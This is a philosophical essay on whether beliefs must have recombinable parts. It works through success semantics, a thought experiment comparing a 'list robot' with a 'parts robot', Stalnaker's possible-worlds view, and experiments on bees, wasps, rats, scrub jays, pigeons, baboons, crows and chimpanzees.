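Success semantics has its own reason to require flexible use, since an action almost always depends on several beliefs at once. Nye and Yoldas explain that Whyte dealt with this by starting with whole sets of beliefs. The content of a set is the condition under which the actions it motivates would fulfil the agent's goals. The content of a single belief is then whatever is common to the conditions for all the sets it could belong to.

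Suppose a woman believes that the cookies are in her cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, so she goes to the kitchen. Her trip will succeed if both beliefs are true. After moving house, she still believes that the cookies are in the cupboard, but now believes that the cupboard is in the hall, so she goes there. The strongest claim that the two success conditions both imply is that the cookies are in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen or the hall.

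This is still too much, because her belief about the cookies leaves open where the cupboard is. To remove the extra condition, we have to consider what she would do if she believed that the cupboard was in the bedroom, in the garage, and so on, until we have covered every place it might be. Write *p* for the claim that the cookies are in the cupboard and *q* for the claim that the cupboard is in the kitchen. If her belief about the cookies can work both with the belief that *q* and with the belief that not-*q*, the method gives the right result:

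(*p* and *q*) or (*p* and not-*q*) = *p*

If her belief about the cookies could only work together with the belief that *q*, the method would give *p* and *q* together, and nothing would separate the two beliefs. So a belief must be able to work with different beliefs to have a content of its own. But the belief about the cookies stays a single unit throughout this calculation, while the beliefs around it change.

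Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that an agent's success may depend on conditions she knows nothing about, such as whether the cupboard is locked. Whyte's method can exclude some of these conditions from the content of her belief, because they don't matter to every action that relies on it. The lock matters if the woman wants to eat the cookies, but not if she wants to tell a friend where they are.

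Other conditions matter to everything she does. She can't walk to the cupboard or tell a friend about it unless her nerves carry signals to her muscles. If *n* is the claim that they do, the method gives *p* and *n* as the content of her belief about the cookies, even though nobody thinks that belief is partly about nerves. It also adds *n* to the content of all her other beliefs.

Whyte's extra belief that nothing stands in the way would cover the nerves too, but Brandom replied, in a passage that Nanay quotes, that adding it saves the theory only by making it trivial. Suppose the woman believes that it is Tuesday, and that if it is Tuesday then going to the kitchen will get her the cookies. If both beliefs are true, she will get the cookies if she goes. This follows by logic alone, whatever proposition we put in place of "it is Tuesday", so we can't use the guarantee of success to explain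 what makes the belief about Tuesday true.

This objection is serious for the claim that true beliefs guarantee success, but less serious for the more modest claim that they make success more likely. Adding a structural requirement wouldn't answer it, because a woman who can recombine all her concepts may still find the cupboard locked.

Nye and Yoldas extend Whyte's method from beliefs to their parts, which comes closer to supporting a structural requirement. They suggest that a part of a state, such as the part that stands for being moved, gets its content from what the success conditions of all the states containing it have in common. If they are right, a part that occurred in only one belief would have no content of its own, just as a belief that only ever worked with one other belief would have none. So success semantics gives some support to Carruthers's weak version of the constraint,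 on which each concept must combine with some others. But this support depends on beliefs having parts, and a theorist who finds none can assign content only to whole beliefs.

### Twenty states or nine parts

Suppose two robots look after four boxes, A, B, C and D. Each box may be hot, wet, heavy, full or locked, so a robot could have 4 × 5 = 20 different beliefs that assign one property to one box. The list robot has a separate state for each of these beliefs. The parts robot has nine reusable parts, four for the boxes and five for the properties, and it forms a belief by joining a box part to a property part.

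Both robots use their beliefs flexibly. When either one believes that box A is hot, it uses padded grips to move the box, keeps butter away from it, and parks next to it if its own battery is cold. Suppose that each of the five properties matters to the three goals of moving boxes safely, keeping food fresh and keeping the battery warm. The list robot then needs 20 × 3 = 60 connections between its states and its goals. The parts robot needs only 5 × 3 = 15 rules, because each rule, such as the one about moving hot boxes, applies to any box.

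An observer could not tell the two robots apart by watching them with these four boxes. Definition R assigns both robots the same twenty contents, because each belief would lead both to take the same actions, and those actions would succeed under the same conditions.

Then somebody delivers a fifth box, E. Once the parts robot has a part that stands for E, it can think that E is hot, wet, heavy, full or locked, and it can already use its fifteen rules to decide what to do in each case. The list robot's camera may detect the new box, but the robot has no state about it. Engineers would have to add five states and fifteen connections.

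| | List robot | Parts robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for four boxes | 20 whole states | 9 parts |
| Beliefs available about four boxes | 20 | 20 |
| Connections or rules for three goals | 60 | 15 |
| New thoughts once a part for box E is in place | 0 | 5 |

A success semanticist might reply that a readiness to form new beliefs is also a disposition, so the theory can take it into account. It can do so for beliefs about E. But R defines the belief that box A is hot by what that belief would lead the robot to do, which is the same for both robots. Under R, their difference over E is therefore no reason to treat their beliefs about A differently.

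The list robot passes every test we have considered so far. Its belief that box A is hot serves several projects, and engineers could add as many more as Evans or Nye and Yoldas wanted. That belief can also work alongside many beliefs about the other boxes, so Whyte's method can isolate its content. The robot even has every combination of the four boxes and five properties, like Evans's speaker who has memorised a hundred sentences. Only a new box or property shows that it can't recombine anything.

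We could also look for the difference in what the robots lose when they are damaged, but this kind of evidence can mislead us. Of Evans's two speakers of the hundred-sentence language, only the one who learned separate words can lose ten sentences by forgetting one name. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* relates a case from Davies in which a speaker stores the meanings of a hundred sentences one by one, in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. Two kinds of nutrient, which have nothing to do with what the sentences mean, keep the memory cells alive. When the supply fails, the speaker loses sentences in just the pattern we would expect if she had forgotten a word, although she never stored words separately.

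Davies suggested looking at how beliefs change as well as how they are lost. If padded grips start to melt on hot boxes, the parts robot has to revise one rule, while the list robot has to correct its connections for A, B, C and D separately. Revision is better evidence than loss because the change spreads between beliefs that are related in meaning. But *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the worry that somebody could tell another nutrient story to fit the pattern of revision.

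Such a story is easy to tell for the robots. Engineers could install a program in the list robot that copies each correction about a hot box to the other hot boxes and creates five connected states whenever a new box arrives. The list robot would then do everything that the parts robot does. Someone who follows Fodor and looks for parts in the vehicle might insist that the robot still has only a list, though a longer one. On Evans's view, it is hard to see what the robot would still lack, because a single ability to deal with heat would now help explain its beliefs about every hot box. The requirement that a believer recombine its concepts is most plausible as a requirement on abilities, because it then concerns something that affects what the believer can do.

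### Could a belief have no parts at all?

Some philosophers see no need for beliefs to have parts. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker proposed that to believe that *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. This is very close to success semantics. Stalnaker took the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. The content of the belief that box A is hot is the set of all worlds in which box A is hot, and no part of this set corresponds to the box or to heat.

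Each of the twenty facts about the four boxes may hold or not, so there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, ways for the boxes to be. A robot with no information rules out none of them. When it comes to believe that A is hot, it rules out half, leaving 524,288. If it also comes to believe that B is wet, 262,144 remain. A is hot in all of these, so a robot that believes that A is hot and B is wet also believes that A is hot.

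Stalnaker can therefore explain why some beliefs follow from others without dividing beliefs into parts, which weakens the argument from Susie's reasoning about the soup. But his explanation attributes too many beliefs to people. If a believer's state is one set of worlds, she believes everything that follows from her beliefs, including every theorem of mathematics. Stalnaker responded that a person may have several belief states that she has not combined. She can then fail to draw a conclusion because its premises belong to different states.

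In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez also uses success semantics without relying on sentences in the believer's head, to say what animals and infants without language believe. An observer works out what the animal is trying to get and then asks what would have to be true for its behaviour to succeed. This method can assign contents to the animal's beliefs without finding parts in them, though it doesn't deny that they have parts.

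Neither approach explains why the ability to have some beliefs comes with the ability to have others. The count of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) possibilities came from a table of four boxes and five properties. When box E arrives, the parts robot can distinguish 2<sup>25</sup> possibilities, while the list robot can still distinguish only 2<sup>20</sup>. Stalnaker's sets describe this difference accurately, but they don't explain why the parts robot gained five beliefs and the list robot gained none. The obvious explanation is that the parts robot has an ability to think of things as hot, which it can apply to a new box.

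Bermúdez's method has a related difficulty. An observer who says that a chicken believes caterpillars are poisonous describes the belief with a subject and a predicate, which suggests that the chicken has a concept of poison. But the success condition would be the same if the chicken had only a single state with no parts, so it can't show that the chicken has that concept.

A defender of beliefs without parts can accept all this. Perhaps most brains that contain beliefs do have reusable parts, because storing every belief separately would take too much learning, and perhaps it is psychology's job to explain how they work. The defender can reasonably reply that a state could still be a belief without having parts, just as a penguin is a bird even though most birds fly. To deny that the list robot has its twenty beliefs, we would need Peacocke's premise that nobody can think of one thing as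 hot without knowing what it would be for anything else to be hot.

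## Do bees and wasps recombine what they represent?

Some insects may have states with parts, even if beliefs don't need them. Carruthers argues in *On Being Simple Minded* (2004) that honeybees have such states, because the same information about where food is can guide a bee to the food and then home. He doesn't claim this for all insect behavior. For example, a wasp that measures its nest with its own body may use the measurement for only one purpose.

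### One belief, two flights

Suppose a bee has found nectar 200 metres north of its hive. Slightly reworded, the two inferences that Carruthers attributes to it are:

| | Flying out | Flying home |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the food | The nectar is 200 metres north of the hive | The nectar is 200 metres north of the hive |
| Belief about its position | Here is the hive | Here is the nectar |
| Desire | Nectar | The hive |
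| Action | Fly 200 metres north | Fly 200 metres south |

The bee flies out by a simple rule: if what it wants lies at a certain distance and direction from where it is, it flies that far in that direction. To get home by the same rule, it first has to convert the belief "the nectar is 200 metres north of the hive" into "the hive is 200 metres south of the nectar". This swaps the two places and reverses the direction, so if bees really do it, their beliefs have parts that they can rearrange.

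But the flight home has a simpler explanation. Bees also navigate by path integration, continually adding up the distances and directions they have flown since leaving the hive. A bee at the flowers therefore already has an estimate of the way home and can follow it without using any belief about nectar.

The waggle dance provides better evidence. A forager that has found something good runs in a figure of eight on the vertical comb inside the hive, waggling through the middle. The angle of this waggle run from the vertical gives the direction of the place relative to the sun, and the length of the run gives the distance. The dance doesn't indicate what is at the place. Bees that follow the dance and then fly out, called recruits, learn this by sampling what the dancer is carrying, which may be nectar, pollen, water or tree sap. So a recruit gets the place and the substance from different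 sources, and any substance can come with any place.

A sceptic can reply that the recruited bee never combines the taste of the nectar with the location the dance indicates. The taste may just trigger a routine for flying there. Carruthers answers that bees ignore dances for rich nectar if it is too far away, so they must weigh the distance against the value of the food. This is weak evidence for a belief, since a simple mechanism could weigh one signal against the other.

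In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers gives a better answer, based on the biologist Thomas Seeley's observations of foragers whose feeding site had run low the evening before. The next morning, a few of them occasionally flew out to check the site. The rest waited in the hive and watched dances, but didn't fly to the other sites the dancers indicated. They left only when a bee carrying nectar danced for their old site. The sceptic's routine would have sent them to the other sites too. These bees seem to have remembered that a particular place had held nectar, and to have used the dance to update that memory.

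Carruthers also considers whether a bee might have a separate system for each job. It would need at least five systems, for scouting, returning to the hive, deciding whether to dance, going back to known food and following other bees' dances. Each would have to repeat much the same calculations of distance and direction, which would demand a lot of a small brain. This makes separate systems unlikely but does not rule them out.

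### The digger wasp

The female Australian digger wasp lays her eggs in a burrow and builds a tower over the entrance, with a bell hanging from the top to keep out a smaller parasitic wasp. She makes the tower three of her body lengths high before she starts the bell. Carruthers asks whether she therefore has a concept of three body lengths.

Her responses to interference suggest that she doesn't. If experimenters gradually bury the tower while she is building it, she keeps adding to it. But if they bury it after she has started on the bell, she carries on with the bell, which ends up half on the ground and useless. If they drill a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole instead of repairing it.

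Carruthers explains all this as a series of inborn routines, each with a simple rule for when to stop. The wasp's measurement of the tower ends one routine and starts the next. Success semantics might still give this state a content, because starting the bell is useful only if the tower is high enough. But nothing she does suggests she can use the measurement for anything else, such as checking the tower again later or judging the depth of a hole. If she can't, she has no concept of this length even on the weak version of the generality constraint, which requires each concept to combine with some others.

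### Thoughts that bees may never have

Carruthers admits that bees probably never have certain thoughts, even though they seem to have the parts needed to form them. Scouts looking for a new home judge each cavity by its size, entrance, dampness and distance from the colony, but he doubts that any scout ever thinks that cavity A is 200 metres north of cavity B.

Carruthers replies that bees may have no reason to think this. Most people have never thought that mountains are harder to eat than rocks, although it follows from what they believe, and nobody concludes that their beliefs lack structure. He says the difference between bees and people is just that "bees don't do philosophy".

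This comparison works only if bees could have the thought. People understand the sentence about mountains as soon as they read it, but bees can't be tested with sentences. Carruthers offers a second explanation, in case bees have no mental map of their surroundings. They would then store only each place's distance and direction from the hive, and would be unable to work out where two of those places lie relative to each other. Under the strong version of the constraint, this inability would count against them.

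Carruthers's account of why humans can combine their concepts so freely has a similar problem. In *Invertebrate Minds*, he attributes this to our capacity for supposing things, as when a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. He holds that a creature could have beliefs without this capacity, and he may well be right. But if bees can't suppose anything, they probably lack some combinations because they can't form them, not only because they have no interest in them.

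### Nectar on a lake

James and Carol Gould's lake experiment seemed to show bees considering an unusual combination and rejecting it. As Carruthers describes it, the Goulds trained two groups of bees to visit weak sugar solutions. One group fed at a boat out in mid-lake and the other fed on the shore, and both had equally far to fly. When the Goulds made both solutions much stronger, both groups danced on their return. Many recruits flew to the shore, but none flew to the boat.

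More recruits came as the Goulds moved the boat towards the far shore, so the bees weren't simply unwilling to fly over water. Perhaps they compared the location indicated by the dance with their memory of the landscape and rejected the idea of nectar in the middle of a lake. To do this, they would have had to combine what they knew about nectar, lakes and the location.

Elisabeth Camp argues that this design can't separate a lack of reason from a lack of ability, because the boat would get no recruits either way. Bees might stay at home because they have considered the thought that there is nectar on the lake and rejected it. They might also have no reason to form the thought, since flowers don't grow on lakes, or be unable to form it.

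Tautz, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Honeybee Odometry*, came across a similar result while studying how bees measure distance. They moved a feeder in steps along a 580-metre route over 190 metres of land, 240 metres of water (by boat) and 150 metres of an island. The trained bees kept visiting the feeder and danced vigorously. A few recruits arrived while it was on land, but very few came while it was on the water. Recruits reappeared when the boat reached the island, and some were searching along the shore shortly before it landed. On a second route of the same length, entirely over land, recruits came to every position.

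Carruthers calls this "the identical result", but it's weaker than what the Goulds reported. Tautz and colleagues counted the recruits that arrived at the feeder, so a bee that set out and lost its way would look the same as one that never left. They suggested four possible explanations:

- The dances for places on the water may have been too imprecise, although the boat was large and was the only object on the lake.
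- Experienced foragers sometimes help recruits by buzzing around a feeder, and they did not do so over the water.
- Recruits may have flown at a different height from the trained bees and so misjudged the distance.
- Recruits may have known that the danced location was on water and decided not to go, as the Goulds had proposed.

A further complication is their main finding that each metre flown over water lengthened the dance much less than a metre over land. Bees measure distance by how much of the scene moves past their eyes, and water gives them little to see. At the rates Tautz and colleagues report, 240 metres of water lengthened the dance by roughly as much as 67 metres of land. The near shore of the island was 430 metres from the hive, but a recruit that interpreted the dance as if the whole route were over land would expect food at about 257 metres, well inside the lake. Recruits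 came to the island anyway. Either they didn't compare the dance with a memory of the lake, or they also remembered the lake as shorter than it was.

Wray, Klein and colleagues (2008), in *Honeybees do not reject dances for ‘implausible’ locations*, repeated the lake test and concluded, contrary to the Goulds, that bees don't reject dances for food on a lake. The test therefore no longer supports the claim that bees check dances against what they know of the landscape, or the argument that they can't think of nectar on a lake because they stay at home. But the result doesn't show that bees can have that thought, because a recruit that heads for the boat may simply be flying the danced distance and direction without thinking about the lake.

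### Starting from the wrong place

A better experiment would give bees a reason to use a combination they don't normally need. Recruits normally start from the hive, so they only have to fly the distance and direction the dance indicates. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the starting point in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*.

The researchers trained dancers to visit a feeder 384 metres from the hive, 60 degrees east of north. They caught recruits as they left the hive, carried some in a dark box to one of five other sites, and tracked the recruits by radar. None of the 369 recruits tested had ever found food at the feeder. The feeder had no scent and was hard to see, and only 3 of the 47 recruits released at the hive landed on it.

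A recruit that had only a flying instruction would fly 384 metres in the danced direction from wherever it started, and then search around the wrong place. The recruits first flew in roughly the danced direction, although those released east of the feeder cut this flight short. But many then searched closer to the real feeder than to where the instruction would have taken them. At the five release sites, 17, 28, 45, 69 and 94 per cent did so.

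The three highest figures come from sites east of the feeder. The hive was to the west, so a bee drifting home from those sites would also get closer to the feeder. Wang and colleagues excluded the final flights home from their analysis, which reduces this worry but doesn't entirely remove it.

They also counted how many recruits made at least one sustained run towards the real feeder. More than half did so at every release site, compared with 82 per cent of those released at the hive. For comparison, they took bees that didn't know the area from a distant hive and released them at two of the sites. None of these bees made such a run at one site, but 38 per cent did at the other, so some runs towards the feeder evidently happen by accident. The results still suggest that knowing the area helped recruits search in the right place.

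To see what the recruits may have worked out, take the hive as the starting point of a grid. The feeder is then about 333 metres east and 192 metres north. Suppose a recruit recognises a landmark 600 metres east and 100 metres north of the hive. It can find its course by subtracting its own position from the feeder's:

(333 − 600, 192 − 100) = (−267, 92)

So it should fly 267 metres west and 92 metres north. This course connects two places other than the hive, much like the thought about two cavities that Carruthers doubted any scout would have.

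Wang and colleagues conclude that bees have a map, meaning a memory that lets them set a course from any place on it to any other. In a statement about the study, Freie Universität Berlin (2023) said that bees have such a map "just like humans". Other researchers had long been sceptical, and thirteen signed a letter by Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*. Randolf Menzel, a senior author of Wang's study, had accepted in *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019) that earlier results might have a simpler explanation, in which bees add the route signalled by a dance to a route they remember.

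In the example, the recruit might remember only that home is 600 metres west and 100 metres south of the landmark. Adding the danced route from the hive to the feeder gives the same course as before:

(−600, −100) + (333, 192) = (−267, 92)

The dispute about maps matters less for the generality constraint than for biology, because on either explanation the bee combines something it remembers with something it has just learned from a dance, and uses the result to guide a flight it has never made.

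### Two studies from 2025

In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues tested whether bees can correct their course without landmarks. They caught bees leaving the hive and sent them through a 2-metre tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees away from the food. When they came out, both experienced foragers and new recruits turned back towards where the food should have been. Their average direction was right, but individual bees' directions varied widely.

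Hadjitofi and colleagues suggest that the bees combined the route to the food with a record of their detour. A bee that did this after a 45-degree detour should turn by 52 degrees, whereas one that resumed its original direction should turn by 45. A seven-degree difference is hard to detect among such scattered flights. Since resuming a direction requires no combination, this experiment gives less support to recombination than the radar study does.

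Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, asked whether a dance makes recruits expect particular landmarks. Their dancers had flown north along a gravel road. They released recruits at the hive, beside a second, similar road, or on open grassland 185 metres from the second road. All 21 recruits released at the hive flew off in a fairly straight line, as did 19 of the 24 released by the second road and 12 of the 21 released on the grassland. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but their later searches differed more clearly. Those released by the second road searched along it and a neighbouring road, while those released on the grassland mostly stayed near their release point.

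The dance carries no information about roads. Wang and colleagues conclude that recruits use their own memory of the area to work out what they should see on the way. Alternatively, bees might simply like following roads, but recruits from a distant hive didn't follow the same roads when released there. Nor did one group of local recruits whose dancers had reached their feeder across grassland. Another such group, released at the same spot by the second road, did search partly along it, but their dancers' feeder was on that road. The evidence that recruits expect to see a road is therefore suggestive, but less direct than the evidence that they can work out where the food is.

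### Does a bee have one concept of its hive?

In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues that bees lack concepts even if their brains carry out complicated calculations. He starts from Carruthers's own view that animal minds consist of many specialised systems, or modules, which share little information. Bees seem to find their way by gravity and smell inside the hive, and by sight and the sun outside it.

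His first objection is that if each module has its own way of representing the hive and uses it for different tasks, there is little reason to say that the bee has one concept of the hive. The bee might need to be inside to think that the hive smells of wax, and outside to think that the hive is blue.

His second objection is about generality. He imagines a bee with one module for recognising flowers, which can represent green, yellow and red, and another for navigation, which can represent the hive, green and yellow, but not red. The bee could think that the hive is yellow but not that it is red. It would also use separate abilities to represent yellow when thinking about yellow flowers and a yellow hive. This failure is more basic than a missing combination, because Evans based the constraint on the idea that a thinker uses the *same* ability in different thoughts.

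Aguilera Dreyse says that the example about colours is fictional, and what we know about the dance counts against such complete isolation. A recruit follows the dance in the dark hive, where direction is shown relative to gravity, and then flies outside using the sun as its reference. So it carries information about where food is relative to the hive from one setting to the other. If the radar study is right, recruits also combine this information with their memory of landmarks. This is good evidence that bees use the same ability to think about places in different settings, though it doesn't show the same for colours or smells.

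He also objects that the weak version of the constraint is too easy to satisfy, because a module with a few inborn combinations would pass even if the animal could never use the parts in any other way. This is a fair objection to the weak version as a definition, but bees use places more flexibly than such a module would allow. A recruit can learn from a dance about a location it has never visited, and the radar study suggests that it can head there from a starting point the dancer never used. Its brain could hardly contain a separate inborn state for every such journey.

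Honeybees therefore probably satisfy the weak version. They can combine different substances with different places, and different destinations with different starting points. We don't know whether they satisfy the strong version, because nobody has shown that they can relate two nest sites to each other or apply one concept of a colour to both flowers and the hive. There is also no good evidence that they can form new combinations without a prompt, as Camp's version requires. Seeley's foragers remembered a site while away from it, but they had been there before. The recruits in the radar study were thinking of a new place because another bee had just danced for it.

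## Do birds and mammals recombine what they represent?

In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Elisabeth Camp imagines a dog that knows several other dogs and treats each of them, at different times, as a partner, a playmate or a threat. The dog may play with Rex in the morning and avoid him in the afternoon, when there is a bone to fight over.

If the dog knows five others, each of which could fill any of three roles, there are fifteen ways to pair a dog with a role. Eight abilities would explain all fifteen, one for keeping track of each dog and one for dealing with each role. Fifteen separate states could produce the same behaviour, but then it would be a coincidence that the dog is wary in the same way of every dog it regards as a threat, and that it still knows where Rex sleeps after he stops being a playmate. The simplest explanation is therefore that the states share parts.

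This explanation could be wrong. Perhaps the dog backs away from bared teeth and plays with anyone who bows, and never represents Rex as anything. We could test this by letting it watch Rex attack another dog and seeing how it greets him the next day, when he is calm. Or perhaps it has to learn each pairing from scratch. If it learns that Rex backs down when it barks at him, but never tries barking at the next dog that threatens it, it probably has no general ability to deal with threats.

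The most informative tests use a held-out combination, which is a pairing of familiar elements that is new to the animal. Psychologists designed most of the best-known experiments on birds and mammals to study memory, planning or social knowledge, so for each one we have to work out what, if anything, was new to the animal.

### Rats and a food that made them ill

Experiments by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues suggest that real rats can do more with a bad experience of a food than refuse to eat it, which is all Evans's rat could do. According to Carruthers, the researchers taught rats to get different foods by performing different actions. They then let the rats eat one of the foods and injected them with a drug that made them sick. When the rats could choose between the actions again, they avoided the one that had earned the food they now disliked.

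The researchers delivered no food during this test, so the rats couldn't learn during it that one action led to something nasty. The action itself had also never made them sick. They had to combine their knowledge that the action produced this food with their knowledge, learned at a different time, that the food was nasty.

This rules out the simplest associative explanation, that rewards just strengthen a habit of pressing a lever, because such a habit contains no information about which food the lever produces. But a chain of two associations could still explain the behavior, if the lever reminds the rat of the food and the reminder disgusts it.

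The rats changed their behaviour only if they had tasted the food again between the injection and the test. Similarly, hungry rats work harder for a food than nearly full ones only if they have eaten it while hungry before. Dickinson concludes that rats have to learn what they want. If the rats had simply associated the lever with the food and the food with the sickness, they should not have needed the second taste. However, they may have associated the food with the disgust they felt at the second taste, so an associative explanation remains possible.

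Carruthers also mentions an experiment in which rats found food in two rooms of a maze, one small and dark and the other large and white. The next day, researchers fed them in a different large white room and gave them shocks in a different small dark one. Back in the maze a day later, the rats went straight to the white room, although they had never been shocked in the maze. Even if they were just afraid of small dark rooms, this fear had to act together with a memory of where each room was.

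Both experiments are good evidence of flexible use, because what rats learn in one setting changes what they do in another. They also suggest that the same representation of a food occurs in two states, one about what the lever produces and one about how nasty the food is. The weak version of the generality constraint requires only this of a concept.

### Where the worms are

Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In an experiment that Dickinson and the psychologist Nicola Clayton published in 1998, jays hid peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and wax worms, which they prefer, in the other. They hid one food 124 hours before they could search the tray, and the other 4 hours before. In earlier trials, one group had learned that worms rot over the longer interval. A second had always found fresh worms, because the experimenters replaced the old ones, and a third had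 found that worms disappeared over the longer interval. In the final tests, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds could not see or smell where it had been.

| What the group had learned | Searched the worm side first after 4 hours | Searched the worm side first after 124 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Old worms are rotten | 80% | 0% |
| Old worms are still fresh | 100% | 100% |
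| Old worms have disappeared | 100% | 71% |

The analysis covered only 17 birds. The first two groups had hidden the same foods equally long ago, so forgetting can't explain why only one group avoided the old worms. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review of research on time and memory, later experiments also showed that the jays weren't relying on how familiar each tray was.

One weakness of the design is that a bird with two places to search can avoid one only by choosing the other. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) therefore used four trays, including two that the birds had never been able to use. Only four of the 11 jays completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went first to the tray where they had hidden worms, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. After 76 hours, when the worms should have rotted, only one went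 first to the tray with pine nuts. One chose the worms and two chose trays that had never held food. Four other birds took only the long test, and in total three of the eight birds tested at 76 hours went first to the pine nuts, which is close to chance.

Worsfold and colleagues think their results support the earlier findings, because the birds' searches as a whole favoured the pine nuts after the long delay. But this difference was not statistically significant, and with so few birds it is hard to tell whether they remembered what was in each tray or only which trays they had used.

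Zentall (2025) raises a different objection in *Episodic memory in animals?*. Training may have taught the jays to keep a running record of which food is where and whether it is fresh, in which case they need not remember hiding it. This matters a great deal to psychologists who want to know whether jays can relive the past, but much less here, because a jay that keeps a record of the worms on the left being rotten has still combined a kind of food, a place and a condition.

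*Why might animals remember?* describes the strongest evidence that these parts can be separated again. When jays discover that one kind of food has decayed at an unexpected rate, they change their expectations about other food of that kind. A jay can thus come to treat a cache as rotten without having found rotten food there. Its memory of the cache must keep the kind of food available, so that what the jay later learns about worms can change how it treats a cache of worms. The parts robot in the earlier example had the same advantage when it revised a single rule about hot boxes.

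Psychologists who study this kind of memory usually don't test for recombination. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* lists three criteria: the animal must recall what happened, where and when; these features must form a single representation; and the memory must not fix in advance how the animal will use it. A bird could meet the second criterion with a representation whose parts it could never separate, so passing a what-where-when test does not necessarily mean satisfying Evans's generality constraint.

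The evidence about apes is mixed. Danón describes an experiment in which great apes watched someone hide frozen juice and a grape. They went for the juice after five minutes but for the grape after an hour, when the juice had melted. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, however, chimpanzees found their rewards by associating them with locations.

In one experiment that Zentall describes, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. Separately, they learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. The researchers then combined the tasks for the first time by presenting the red and green lights after the lines. The pigeons chose correctly on over 66 per cent of these trials, where guessing would give 50. When the researchers swapped the outcomes so that horizontal lines brought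 food, accuracy rose to over 80 per cent. The pigeons were evidently going by whether they had eaten, not by which lines they had seen.

In a similar experiment, pigeons could report, on over 71 per cent of trials, which side they had just pecked, although the side had been irrelevant to their task. These are impressive cases of flexible use, but the pigeons only needed to follow an old rule, such as "red after food", in new circumstances. They didn't have to form a new thought about food or the lines.

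### Staged quarrels among baboons

Baboon groups are hierarchies of families. Every female in family A outranks every female in family B, and the members of each family are also ranked, for example A1, A2, B1, B2, B3. In a quarrel, only the higher-ranking baboon gives threat-grunts, and only the lower-ranking one screams. Researchers can therefore play recordings from a hidden loudspeaker to simulate quarrels that never took place.

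Seyfarth and Cheney (2007), in *Primate social knowledge and the origins of language*, review a series of such experiments in Botswana. In one, baboons looked towards the loudspeaker longer when C3 grunted and B2 gave a fear-bark than when B2 grunted and C3 gave the fear-bark. They looked less if the strange sequence also included a grunt from A1, which gave B2 a reason to be afraid. The listeners were therefore not just reacting to the unusual pair of calls.

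Thore Bergman and colleagues extended this work in 2003, to find out whether baboons combine what they know about rank with what they know about kinship. They played three kinds of sequence to 19 adult females:

- In a normal quarrel, a higher-ranking female threatened a lower-ranking one.
- In a reversal within a family, B3 threatened B1, for example.
- In a reversal between families, C3 threatened B1, for example.

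The listeners responded much more strongly to rank reversals between families than to those within a family. This makes sense if they understood the consequences, since a reversal within a family usually affects two individuals, whereas one between families may change the rank of everyone in both. Distance in rank cannot explain the result, because families differ in size and the researchers could therefore choose pairs that were equally far apart in the hierarchy, some from the same family and some from different families.

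An associative explanation would have to be more complicated. Baboons spend a lot of time near their relatives, so hearing one baboon may prepare a listener to hear its relative and make the sequence less surprising. This could account for a weak response to reversals within families. It fits less well with another experiment, in which researchers played a grunt from a relative of a baboon that had recently threatened the listener. Over the next hour, the listener behaved less submissively towards the aggressor and that relative, but not towards other members of the aggressor's family. So knowledge of who is related to whom influences how baboons treat each other as well as what surprises them.

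With 20 adult females, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairings of a threatener and a target. A baboon could hardly learn about these one by one, especially as half of them break the hierarchy and almost never happen. Seyfarth and Cheney conclude that baboons represent individuals and calls separately and combine them into something like "Sylvia is threatening Hannah and causing her to scream". They add that a listener can make the same kind of judgement about newcomers.

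As far as anyone can tell, the staged reversals are held-out combinations, because they paired familiar callers and calls in unfamiliar ways. It is less certain how baboons represent newcomers, since these experiments used established members of the group. A good test would be to let a listener see a young female defeat a middle-ranking adult, then play a quarrel between the young female and an even lower-ranking adult. A baboon with reusable concepts should already expect the lower-ranking adult to be the one screaming.

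### Hooks and helpers

In all these experiments, a tray, a light or a call prompted the animal. Camp's middle grade of concepts requires thinking about what is absent, and the usual evidence of such thinking comes from animals that make tools or seek help.

The most famous case is Betty, a New Caledonian crow. In 2002, Alex Weir and colleagues gave Betty and a male crow a choice between a straight wire and a hooked one, to see which they would use to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. On the fifth trial, the male flew off with the hook. Betty tried the straight wire several times without success, then bent it into a hook and pulled up the bucket. She did the same in most later trials, which offered only a straight wire. Danón treats this as robust spontaneous recombination, on the grounds that Betty thought of the wire as something that could become a hook, despite having no experience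 of wire behaving that way.

That is probably too generous. Betty had been choosing between straight and hooked wires for several trials, so at most the idea of making a hooked wire was new to her. In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues also reported that New Caledonian crows bend their stick tools as part of their natural behaviour. Betty may have applied a familiar technique to an unfamiliar material, which is less of an invention.

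Rooks are a better case, because they do not use tools in the wild. Danón reports that four hand-reared rooks with no experience of hooked wire all made hooks and retrieved the food. The researchers attributed this to insight. Three of thirteen Goffin's cockatoos also made a working hook, one of them without step-by-step help, but none managed it on the first trial, so trial and error is harder to exclude for them.

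Chimpanzees can also think ahead about a helper. In *Chimpanzees Recruit the Best Collaborators* (2006), Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello gave chimpanzees a tray of food that they could bring within reach only by pulling both ends of a rope at the same time. A chimpanzee could do this alone unless the ends were too far apart, in which case it needed a partner, who was waiting behind a door that the chimpanzee could unlock. Chimpanzees opened the door far more often when they needed help. In a second experiment, they could let in either of two partners, and after experience with both on a previous day, they chose the more effective one.

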